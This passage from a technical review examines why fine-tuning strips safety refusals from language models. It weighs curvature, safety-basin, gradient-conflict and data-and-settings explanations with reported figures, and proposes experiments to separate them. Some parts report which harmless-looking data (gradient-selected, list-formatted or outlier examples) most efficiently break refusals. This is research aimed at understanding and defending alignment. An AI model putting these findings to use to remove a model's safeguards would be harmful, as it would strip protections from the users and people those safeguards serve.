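| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.016 | 0.0128 |

Doubling the time multiplies the drift by 4 and the harm by 16. The bend comes from the term 0.2*uv*, which makes the best value of one weight depend on the other, and without this term training would not change *v*.

The general case works the same way. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the weights after a short time have moved by

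θ(*t*) − θ(0) = −*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg* + O(*t*³),

where O(*t*³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as *t*³. Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly harmless, and curvature coupling makes the second term push into the sensitive directions. Weighted by *F*^½, the drift is about γ*t*²/2 or more. Harm is half the square of the weighted drift, which gives γ²*t*⁴/8. In the example γ is 2, so the formula again gives 0.5*t*⁴.

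A fourth power starts very slowly, so it fits a long period of little harm followed by a steep rise better than it fits damage within the first few steps. Springer and colleagues nonetheless say it explains why safety collapses so quickly. Early in training, even a slight initial overlap can matter more than curvature. Suppose that in the example the initial gradient had a sensitive part of only 0.01. On its own, this part would move *v* by 0.01*t* and cause a harm of 0.005*t*², which is more than the harm from curvature until *t* reaches 0.1.

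### What the proofs establish

| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| A random update puts about *d*/*n* of its squared length in the sensitive directions | Proved |
| The harm is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ for small updates | Proved, if the aligned model already gives the ideal answers |
| Low-rank sensitivity | Assumed, with some measurements |
| Initial orthogonality | Assumed |
| Curvature coupling | Assumed |
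| Drift grows as *t*² | Proved from the assumptions, for short times and a small enough initial overlap |
| Harm grows as *t*⁴ | The proof has a gap |

The assumption of ideal answers is not a serious problem, because an appendix replaces it with a weaker one. The gap in the last step matters more. The quadratic formula for harm leaves out terms that can be as large as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. At *t* = 0.1, for example, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001. The omitted terms could therefore cancel all of the harm that the theorem is supposed to guarantee.

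The rate probably still holds in the ideal case where the initial movement has no first-order effect on the safety answers. Their probabilities then change in proportion to *t*², and the KL divergence grows as the square of that change, or *t*⁴. The bend in the path contributes to this change, but the model's answers can also respond nonlinearly to movement in the original direction. The theorem accounts only for the bend, and the other effect could add to it or cancel it.

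The theory depends mainly on the assumption of curvature coupling. If *Hg* pointed in a random direction, it too would have only *d*/*n* of its squared length in the sensitive directions, and the original puzzle would remain unsolved. The curvature of the loss explains why the path bends, but not why it bends towards the sensitive directions. One possible reason, which the theory doesn't show to be true, is that refusals and ordinary answers use some of the same computations, so that the best setting of a weight for one task depends on weights that matter for the other.

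The sensitive directions may also rotate during training. Springer and colleagues describe this rotation as one way safe directions become dangerous, but their proof subtracts the amount of rotation from the drift, which weakens the guarantee. The *t*⁴ result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is "inevitable" therefore applies only to models and datasets that meet all three parts of the condition. Four of the same researchers make a more cautious claim in a June 2026 abstract (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), which a paper index lists under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They write that the three properties are "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and that curvature "can induce" drift.

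The theorem also describes training in infinitely small steps along the plain gradient. In practice, developers take larger steps and use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, so an update can point in sensitive directions even if the gradient does not. Step size matters in at least one case, since Qi and colleagues prevented most of the damage from training on dialogue summaries by starting with very small steps.

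### Measurements on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To keep the Fisher matrices manageable, they computed a separate one for each weight matrix and used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. The gradients came from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of layer, which they took as confirmation of low-rank sensitivity.

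However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero in any model. The steep fall among the rest is more informative, but it might be just as steep for other skills. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared refusals with science questions in a model without safety training. The strongest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. This supports the idea that refusal is unusually concentrated.

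In the same paper, alignment made the safety Fisher about 100 times smaller in most layers, and benign fine-tuning then raised it again in the last layers. This complicates the idea that aligned models sit in a sharply curved region. A model with a single weight shows why alignment might have this effect. If the model refuses with probability *p*, and the weight is the log-odds of refusing, the Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times smaller at *p* = 0.99 than at *p* = 0.5. A model that refuses almost every time can therefore look flat at first and become more sensitive as its refusals weaken. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the quadratic formula gives a harm of 0.10, while the true divergence is 0.64.

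For the main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, with LoRA and by changing all the weights. A judge model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
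| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Two of the LoRA runs on Llama did not increase harmfulness, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning did. The model's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either summaries or maths problems. Its probabilities may still have drifted a little, but not enough to affect its answers.

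To predict which datasets do damage, they computed an overlap score from each change in a weight matrix, Δ*W*. With *r* as the compressed version of Δ*W*, the score is

OS = *rᵀ F r*,

which is twice the harm that the quadratic formula predicts. When all the weights were free to change, the financial and medical advice produced high scores, similar to those for answers to harmful requests. Summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths problems produced much lower scores.

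The selected Alpaca examples were the exception. Other researchers had picked them for damaging safety, by matching gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They raised the harmfulness score to about 3.7 in both models, yet their overlap scores did not stand out clearly from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is more varied than the other datasets. This exception matters because the theory is meant to explain this kind of data. A high overlap is less surprising for risky or wrong advice, which is already close to harmful content. Maths problems are arguably a second exception, since they gave Qwen a harmfulness score of 3.42 despite their low overlap.

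The overlap score also depends on both the direction and the size of an update. Doubling the length of Δ*W* quadruples the score, so a dataset could score highly just because it changes the weights more. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would isolate the effect of direction.

With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may add strong new directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that it may amplify curvature coupling, which the score does not measure. By contrast, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure after fine-tuning, whichever method is used.

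Springer and colleagues measured neither curvature coupling nor the *t*⁴ rate. They say the coupling takes too much computation to calculate. But the condition requires only the vector *Hg*, not the whole matrix *H*, and researchers can approximate *Hg* by computing the gradient at the start and again after a tiny step along *g*, then dividing the difference by the size of the step. To test the rate, they could save the model at short intervals and check whether its divergence from the aligned model on safety-related requests grows sixteenfold when the training time doubles.

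Published results are only rough evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, attack success rose by 21 percentage points after two steps and by 75 after four. The rise after four steps is 3.6 times the rise after two, close to the factor of 4 expected when the gradient points into sensitive directions from the start. But attack success is a poor substitute for KL divergence, and the gradient is most likely to overlap with those directions at the start when the data are harmful.

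### Spillover without a bend

The overlap score describes only where training ended up, so a high score could come from a path that bent towards the sensitive directions or from one that headed there from the first step. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues show in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that an initial overlap is enough to change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

In a simple linear model, the output is the dot product of the weights and the input. Training the model to raise its output on the input (100, 0) by 1 changes the weights by (0.01, 0). Its output on the input (60, 80) then rises by 0.6, although that input was not in the training data. This small change in the weights affects both outputs because both depend on the first weight.

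Awasthi and colleagues prove a version of this for more general models trained on squared error. When there are few examples, training moves the weights almost entirely within the directions given by the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. If moving the weights in every one of these directions affects the outputs on other inputs, training must change those outputs too. The size of the change depends on how much the gradients for the two sets of inputs overlap and on how much training changed the outputs on its own examples. Small steps and penalties on moving the weights do not remove the effect. In their experiments, the overlap predicted how much the other outputs changed, while the similarity of the inputs did not.

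These experiments used only linear and simple non-linear models, and the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. We don't yet know how large the initial overlap is in language models. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that fine-tuning starts in a neutral direction. It proposes that fine-tuning undoes earlier training along a persistent direction set early in the model's training. If so, a model could drift back from the first step, and explaining the drift would not require curvature.

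### The safety basin

Researchers can test another prediction of the *d*/*n* argument without training a model. If safety depends on few directions, a model should keep refusing after a fairly large random change to its weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, had already found this in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families.

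Peng and colleagues chose a random direction and scaled it so that its length in each layer equalled the length of that layer's weights. They then moved the weights along it by different fractions of that length and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered. Up to a certain distance, the models refused about as reliably as before. Beyond it, the number of requests answered rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the safety basin. It had a similar shape when they used a judge model to score the answers or tried a different set of requests, and it was wider in the 13B version of Llama 2 than in the 7B version.

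Llama 2 stopped refusing while it was still fluent, and it stayed fluent until the magnitude of α exceeded about 0.4. In one example, at α = −0.25, it solved a word problem correctly but also complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it still refused the harmful request but failed to solve the word problem. At α = ±0.5, it produced nonsense.

Peng and colleagues explain fine-tuning attacks as movement out of the basin. When they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, each pass through the data moved it further from the aligned model, until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing. The average safety margin across the basin was larger for Llama 2 than for Vicuna, at 85.3 against 73.3. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised attack success to 85.2% in Llama 2 and 89.2% in Vicuna. A four-point difference between two models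 is weak evidence that the width of the basin predicts how well a model withstands fine-tuning.

### Direction matters more than distance

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested whether distance alone determines when a model loses its safety. They compared random directions, fine-tuning directions and directions chosen to do the most damage, all scaled to the same length. Along the most damaging directions, safety collapsed at the smallest distance they tested.

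The fine-tuning directions, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, fell between these extremes. Moving the weights towards the developer's further-trained version of the model was about as safe as moving them randomly. Moving them in the direction set by training on Alpaca was safe for a shorter distance. In the direction set by ten steps of training on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

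Chen and colleagues' result agrees with the main geometric idea of Springer and colleagues, since the harm depends on direction as well as distance. It does not show whether training on Alpaca moves the weights in sensitive directions from the start or only later, because Chen and colleagues examined only the straight line from the original model to the final one.

Chen and colleagues also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Peng and colleagues had concluded that the basin was unique to safety, because performance on three exam subjects changed gradually. The choice of test may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues saw sharp edges when they marked written answers right or wrong, but smooth curves when they scored the likelihood of answers. In their Llama and Qwen models, the basin for safety was as large as the one for general knowledge, and the one for coding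 was smaller. Safety in these models is therefore not especially fragile under random changes, but it fails unusually quickly in the directions that harmful training takes.

The difference between likelihood and pass-or-fail scores also helps reconcile the sudden edge of the basin with the smooth growth in Springer and colleagues' theory. A model that always writes its most probable first word keeps refusing until another opening becomes more probable, as in the "I" and "Sure" example, and then its answer changes completely. Chen and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changes within the basin while the result stays correct.

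### What a wide basin can guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove that a basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, however malicious. Suppose that, after adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, the model still passes a safety test with probability *q*. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total length of *D*, the noisy fine-tuned model passes with a probability of at least

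Φ( Φ⁻¹(*q*) − *D*/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they found a basin with σ = 0.003 and *q* of at least 0.9. If *D* is also 0.003, the guarantee is 61%, and if *D* is 0.006, it is 24%.

These distances are extremely small. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 250, because the length grows with the square root of the number of weights. Changing every weight by one millionth gives a *D* of 0.08, which reduces the guarantee to almost zero. The basin's width in a random direction is therefore about 80,000 times the distance over which the theorem offers much protection against an attack. The *d*/*n* calculation gives reason to expect such a gap, since a model can withstand a large random change and still fail after a tiny change in a well-chosen direction.

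Larger models had wider basins in both studies, but in TamperBench they were no harder to attack. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' account, because having more weights makes a random change less likely to move the model in the sensitive directions but doesn't stop training from doing so. The result is harder to explain if distance from the edge of the basin protects a model.

The basin's width also depends on which directions researchers choose. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. It reports that changes at right angles to this direction quickly break safety, and therefore calls the basin narrow. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, and Peng and colleagues found that random changes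 are safe for some distance. The two results are compatible only if the harmful changes in *AsFT* lie in unusual directions, or if the teams mean different distances by "quickly" and "narrow".

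## The view that training data and settings explain the damage

In the basin experiments, whether a model kept refusing depended on how far and in what direction its weights moved. Whoever does the fine-tuning has a lot of control over both, because the examples set the direction of each step and the settings affect its length. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in the new training more than in the aligned model. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train only on a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Refusals may disappear in the same way, even if they are no more fragile than other skills.

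The best evidence for this view is that the outcome varies widely even when the model stays the same. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples has raised its attack success rate to 4% or 71%, depending on which examples the researchers used.

### Gradient conflict

A training step on one example also changes the model's loss on other examples. Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, *g*(*z*′) the gradient for a harmful request with a compliant answer, and η the learning rate. After one plain gradient step on *z*, the loss on the harmful answer falls by about

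η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on *z* makes the harmful answer more probable, even if *z* itself is harmless. Gradient conflict is the opposite case, a negative sum. A harmless example conflicts with a refusal if fitting the example makes the refusal less probable.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for a harmful answer is (3, 4). If a harmless example has the gradient (4, 3), the dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. With a learning rate η of 0.01, one training step on that example lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.24, which makes the answer about 27% more probable. For an example with the gradient (4, −3), the dot product is zero, so a step on it has no immediate effect on the harmful answer.

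Dividing the sum by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used such gradient comparisons to find the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that do the most damage. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples, using five random seeds for each set, and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers to 520 harmful requests.

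| Training data (100 examples each) | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random, from Dolly | 8.2% |
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| List questions from Alpaca | 39.4% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 41.0% |
| Selected by gradient, from Dolly | 53.3% |
| Maths questions from Alpaca | 56.3% |
| Harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Selected by gradient, from Alpaca | 66.5% |

The selected Alpaca examples did as much damage as openly harmful ones. They also did more damage than random examples in Llama-3-8B-Chat (43.3% versus 25.9%) and Gemma-7B (48.8% versus 34.2%), so the conflict is not limited to one model's weights.

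Learning the task does not fully explain the damage either. Fine-tuning on the maths problems that the comparison ranked as most dangerous raised attack success to 53.4%, while fine-tuning on the least dangerous raised it to 19.4%. The two models solved 21.0% and 19.2% of new maths problems. The gap in safety is much wider than the gap in skill, although the safety result for the second model varied a lot between runs.

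Many of the selected examples asked for lists or calculations. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers to random Alpaca examples as lists, keeping the content much the same, attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data may change the model's first words from an apology to the first item of a list. If so, gradient conflict would be one way that harmless data disturb the opening words that alignment depends on.

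Similarity to harmful answers alone does not predict the damage. The Dolly examples most similar to harmful answers raised attack success to only 4.9%, while the least similar raised it to 47.9%. Ranking the examples worked much better when it also considered their similarity to refusals. A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request probably share much of their gradients, and only the difference between them favours compliance.

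The average similarity to harmful answers was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for maths problems and −0.04 for random examples. But the maths problems did about as much damage as the lists, and the random examples did some damage even though the first training step on them should have made harmful answers less probable. The conflict may develop only later in training. Guo and colleagues also found that samples with little conflict still raised attack success above 52%.

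### Unusual examples

Some harmless data do severe damage even when they aren't chosen for their similarity to harmful data. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for outliers, harmless examples that are unusual for the aligned model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of them raised its average harmfulness score, on a 5-point scale, from 1.18 to 3.47 when the outliers came from Alpaca and to 3.71 when they came from Dolly. A hundred harmful examples raised it to 3.55, and random examples left it at about 1.2. The outliers also weakened the safety of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and newer Llama models.

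Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so they may do damage both by moving the weights further and by moving them in a bad direction. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, and that adding as few as five safety examples reduced it.

Fine-tuning on examples with very short answers also severely damaged safety. Guan and colleagues attribute this to shallow alignment, since a short answer consists entirely of opening words. But the resulting models answered harmful requests in a word or two, which limited the practical harm.

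### Instruction-style and task-style data

Alpaca and Dolly are instruction-style datasets made up of open-ended requests. Many companies instead train on task-style data, in which every example has the same form and a definite answer, as in a multiple-choice test. *Mimicking User Data* (2024) found that harmless task-style data rarely reduced safety, but that the same data rewritten as instructions reduced it, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. Instruction-style examples may teach a model to comply with requests in general, while task-style examples change how it handles one recognisable kind of input.

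*DataRx* (2026) reports that task-style data can also do serious damage. It covers three models, seven tasks and two learning rates, one ten times the other. Mistral, which started with the weakest safety behaviour, lost much of it even at the lower rate. The paper suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk because they used well-aligned models and cautious learning rates. The higher rate gave better accuracy on most tasks, so a company that measures only performance on its own task has a reason to choose it.

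### Similarity to the alignment data

Alignment data may also affect how well refusals last. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests whether later training does more damage when its examples resemble the original safety examples. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the researchers aligned the base versions of Llama 2 themselves. They used general instructions and 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the later data. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal states, not its gradients.

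The table shows the share of harmful answers from the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples. Before the later training, the share was about 7%.

| Later training data | Similar safety examples | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| List questions | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |

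Across both model sizes and both amounts of safety data, the models aligned on similar safety examples ended up more harmful in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 12 points. The effect is consistent but small compared with the total damage. In the 13B model, where the gaps were largest, part of the difference existed before the later training. With 5,000 safety examples, that model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time after alignment on similar examples and 10.3% after alignment on dissimilar ones.

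### Which features of a dataset matter

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for simpler warning signs, such as answer length. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, stopping each run at the same loss, and then attacked the models with three kinds of adversarial prompt. The attack success rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on engineering, legal or cybersecurity data, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on the two harmful datasets.

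The increases from the four harmless datasets are too small to mean much. The percentages correspond to 80 test requests per attack, so the largest increase, 2.9 points, is seven more successes in 240 attempts. This supports the idea that ordinary data need not do serious damage, at least when training uses LoRA and stops early.

Attack success correlated with longer answers, more toxic prompts and less varied vocabulary in the answers, and each correlation was 0.71 in size. Pandey and colleagues report that these correlations are highly significant, with *p*-values of about 0.001. But those *p*-values match 18 independent observations, which suggests that they counted each of the six datasets three times, once per attack. With six observations, a correlation of 0.71 has a *p*-value of about 0.1. The two harmful datasets also differ from the rest in several ways, so the study cannot show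 which feature causes the damage.

### How much the settings matter

Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that settings change the result. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca with two learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples behind each step). The harmfulness rate was between 15.8% and 23.6% at the lower learning rate and between 31.5% and 46.4% at the higher one. The smallest batches did the most damage at both learning rates. More passes did not increase the harmfulness rate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. Fraser and colleagues point out that another study found the opposite trend, and that such conflicts are hard to resolve because most researchers run each experiment once with fixed settings.

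Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, arguing that when fine-tuning on harmless data reduces safety, the cause is often poor settings rather than an inherent trade-off. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one step. To compensate, they gave extra passes to runs that learned more slowly. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings they found. Unlike AdvBench, WildJailbreak contains requests written to get around refusals.

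| Model and training data | Test | Ordinary settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | AdvBench | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% |

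Better training settings require no safety data, yet they prevented more than half of the successful attacks on AdvBench in every case. The Llama model's score for following instructions rose slightly when trained on Dolly and fell slightly when trained on Alpaca, so the model had not simply failed to learn.

A good deal of harm remained, however, especially on WildJailbreak. Some of it may have been there before fine-tuning, since Kim and colleagues do not include the original models in that comparison. They also appear to have chosen the best settings using AdvBench, which would make the AdvBench results look somewhat too good. The models trained with the best settings scored 5 to 9 points lower on harmless requests from WildJailbreak.

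The choice of data could matter even more than the settings. After the same Llama model was trained on 15,000 examples from Orca, a dataset of detailed answers written by GPT-4, no attacks on AdvBench succeeded. After training on 50,000 examples, one of 520 requests succeeded. Orca resembled a set of safety data slightly more than Alpaca and Dolly did, but Kim and colleagues consider all three similarities too low to explain the difference.

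They also tried averaging the weights during training, to keep the model close to where it began. After each step, the averaged weights become

θ(average) ← *m* θ(average) + (1 − *m*) θ(current).

With *m* = 0.25, attack success after training on Dolly fell to 2.7%, but it is unclear why. According to the formula, the original weights' share of the average after *t* steps is only 0.25ᵗ, which is less than one millionth after ten steps. The average should therefore soon be almost the same as the current weights, so something else in the training must explain the improvement.

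Careful fine-tuning settings mainly help people who want to keep a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues found settings that prevented all the measured damage from fine-tuning on ten examples that train a model to obey absolutely, but an attacker would have no reason to use those settings.

### Constraining the loss or the weights

If the new training causes the damage, a developer can try to restrict that training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, use theory to compare two ways to do this. One adds safety examples and minimises the task loss plus λ times the safety loss. The other needs no safety examples and keeps the weights within a distance ε of those of the aligned model.

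Let *G* be the safety gap, the amount by which a model's average loss on the alignment data exceeds the lowest possible loss. For the constraint on the weights, the main bound is

*G*(fine-tuned) ≤ *G*(aligned) + *L*ε,

where *L* limits how fast the alignment loss can change per unit of distance near the aligned model. If *L* is 2 and ε is 0.1, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. This follows almost directly from the definition of *L*, but it is a useful way to divide up the problem, because the developer chooses ε while *L* is a property of the aligned model.

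For the constraint on the loss, the safety gap is at most a term that shrinks like 1/λ, plus terms for how much the added safety examples differ from the original alignment data. The corresponding gap in task performance is at most

λ Σₓ *D*(*x*) · KL(*x*),

where the sum covers only requests *x* that can occur in both the safety data and the task data, *D*(*x*) is how common the request is in the safety data, and KL(*x*) measures how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. Asking for more safety, with a larger λ, can therefore cost more skill.

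If the two datasets have no requests in common, this bound is zero, and a model could learn the task perfectly without losing safety. The result depends on assuming that the model can learn any combination of answers to different requests, so that learning to solve maths problems never has to interfere with refusing to help with fraud. The theory therefore leaves out the interference that makes benign fine-tuning puzzling.

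When Chen and colleagues tested their results on Llama-2-7B, constraining the weights limited task learning more than constraining the loss did. But they used Orca as the alignment data, so their "safety" loss measured how well the model followed general instructions, not whether it refused harmful requests.

An average safety loss can also obscure failures. If 99 refusals become slightly more certain and one disappears, the average may barely change. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore limits how often safety gets worse, rather than limiting the average loss, and reports fewer regressions than standard methods produce.

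### Why the weights still matter

Even gradient conflict depends on the model's weights as well as the data, because the same example has a different gradient in a different model. The bound *L*ε also depends on both. The data and settings can explain why fine-tuning on Orca does almost no damage and fine-tuning on Dolly does a lot, but a small change to the weights can remove refusals only if the model's safety behaviour is sensitive to it.

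Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of such sensitivity. When they added random noise to the weights of an aligned model, it stopped refusing while the quality of its ordinary answers fell only slowly. Noise contains no training examples, so data cannot be the cause. They conclude that safety is partly localised in the weights. The evidence is mixed, though. In the basin experiments, safety in the Llama and Qwen models withstood noise as well as general knowledge did. Kim and colleagues also scored refusals as pass or fail but quality on a graded scale, which can make the contrast look sharper than it is.

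There would be no need to explain the damage by the structure of the weights if refusals were no easier to remove than any other habit. Researchers could test this by teaching a model a harmless habit, such as answering questions about chess in verse, with as much training as it had received for refusals. They could then train one copy on ten chess answers in prose and another on ten harmful answers, with the same settings. If the first copy lost its habit as quickly and as broadly as the second lost its refusals, the damage could be explained without assuming that refusals are especially fragile.

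A second test would compare models that refuse equally often but differ in how many weights their refusals depend on. If fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings removed refusals equally fast in all of them, the number of weights would not matter either.

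## What each explanation predicts

All five views can explain why fine-tuning removes refusals. To choose between them, researchers need experiments for which the views predict different results.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every question, yet a single gradient step, even on harmless data, can misalign one and leave the other aligned. The proof does not show that ordinary alignment training produces such fragile models. But it means that researchers cannot tell from a refusal rate, however carefully measured, how well the refusals will survive further training. To find out, they have to change the weights, the internal states or the training itself and observe the effect.

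The table gives the outcome to expect under each view for seven such experiments. Few of the papers behind the five views state these predictions outright, so most entries are inferences from each view's proposed mechanism. "Located weights" are weights identified as important for refusal by a search such as Wei and colleagues'.

| View | Freeze the located weights | Spread safety over more weights | Probe for recognition of harm after an attack | Retrain on a few refusals | Change only the dataset | Restrain early tokens | Attack a model that never learned the harmful material |
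|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few weights | Refusals last much longer | Attacks need more training | Either result | Quick recovery | Damage follows the gradients on the located weights | Some protection | Refusals go, but answers are poor |
| Small change | Little protection | Little gain unless the whole change grows | Recognition intact | Quick recovery | Damage varies (not under elasticity) | Some protection | Refusals go, but answers are poor |
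| First words | Little protection | Little gain unless it reaches later words | Recognition intact | Quick recovery | Damage follows unfamiliar openings | Strong protection | Refusals go, but answers are poor |
| Curvature | Protection that fades | Attacks slow down if peak sensitivity falls | Either result | Quick recovery | Damage follows movement in sensitive directions | Slower drift | Refusals go; no prediction about answers |
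| Data and settings | No better than freezing random weights | No gain | Depends on the data | Quick recovery | Damage follows gradient conflict | Some protection | Answers only as good as the new data |
| **Does the test separate the views?** | Yes | Partly | Weakly | No | Only by what predicts the damage | Only if compared with late tokens | Hardly |

### Why the predictions differ

Freezing the located weights during fine-tuning is the test that best separates the views. If an attack works by damaging those weights, refusals should last much longer when they are frozen. On the small-change and first-words views, training can reach the same compliant answers through other weights, so freezing should have little effect. If the data and settings determine the result, freezing should help only by slowing the learning, and freezing random weights should help just as much.

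The curvature entry is less obvious because curvature alone does not predict that a freeze will fail. In the earlier example with two weights, all the harm came from movement in *v*, so freezing *v* would have prevented it despite the curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* attributes the failure of a fixed restriction to the sensitive directions rotating during training, so that the restriction ends up protecting the wrong ones. If so, remeasuring the directions at intervals and updating the restriction should make it work. If this did not help, it would count against the curvature view.

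If safety is easy to remove because it depends on a small number of weights, spreading it over more weights should slow attacks. On the curvature view, whether spreading helps depends on how it changes the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 100, and training spreads this over 100 directions with an eigenvalue of 1 each. Moving the weights by 0.1 within the sensitive directions then causes a harm of 0.005 instead of 0.5. The average harm from a random update stays the same, because it depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues.

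In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) spread refusal across more neurons by switching off those that contribute most to it while they train the model to refuse. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a similar method that identifies the most important neurons repeatedly during training, because they change. The prediction in the table concerns fine-tuning, but Xie and colleagues' main tests remove neurons from the finished model. A model that doesn't depend on any small set of neurons could pass such tests and still lose its refusals when fine-tuned.

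A probe can show whether an attacked model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The small-change and first-words views imply that it does, so a clear loss of recognition would count against both. The few-weights view fits either result, because the safety-critical weights might help the model recognise harm or only respond to it. The curvature theory covers changes in the model's answers but not recognition. A probe trained before the attack can also fail because the information has moved within the model, which is why *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes new probes trained on each fine-tuned model.

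Retraining an attacked model on a few refusals cannot show which explanation is right. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single safety example fully restored safety in five fine-tuned models, and attributes this to the low-rank structure of the safety gradient. But recovery should also be quick if few weights need repair, if only the opening words of a response have to change, or if models follow their latest training data. A more informative experiment would use the same refusals to train a model that had never had safety training, for comparison. If the attacked model learned to refuse much faster than this one, some of the effect of its earlier training must have survived.

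All the views except the elasticity theorem are compatible with some datasets doing more damage than others. The theorem does not take the content of the data into account. To tell the other views apart, researchers have to test which property of the data predicts the damage. For example, they could rewrite only the first few words of each training answer in the model's usual style. If the first-words view is right, this should prevent most of the damage.

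Restraining early tokens during fine-tuning should give some protection whichever view is correct, because it reduces the largest gradients. Only the first-words view predicts that restraining later tokens equally strongly would give little protection.

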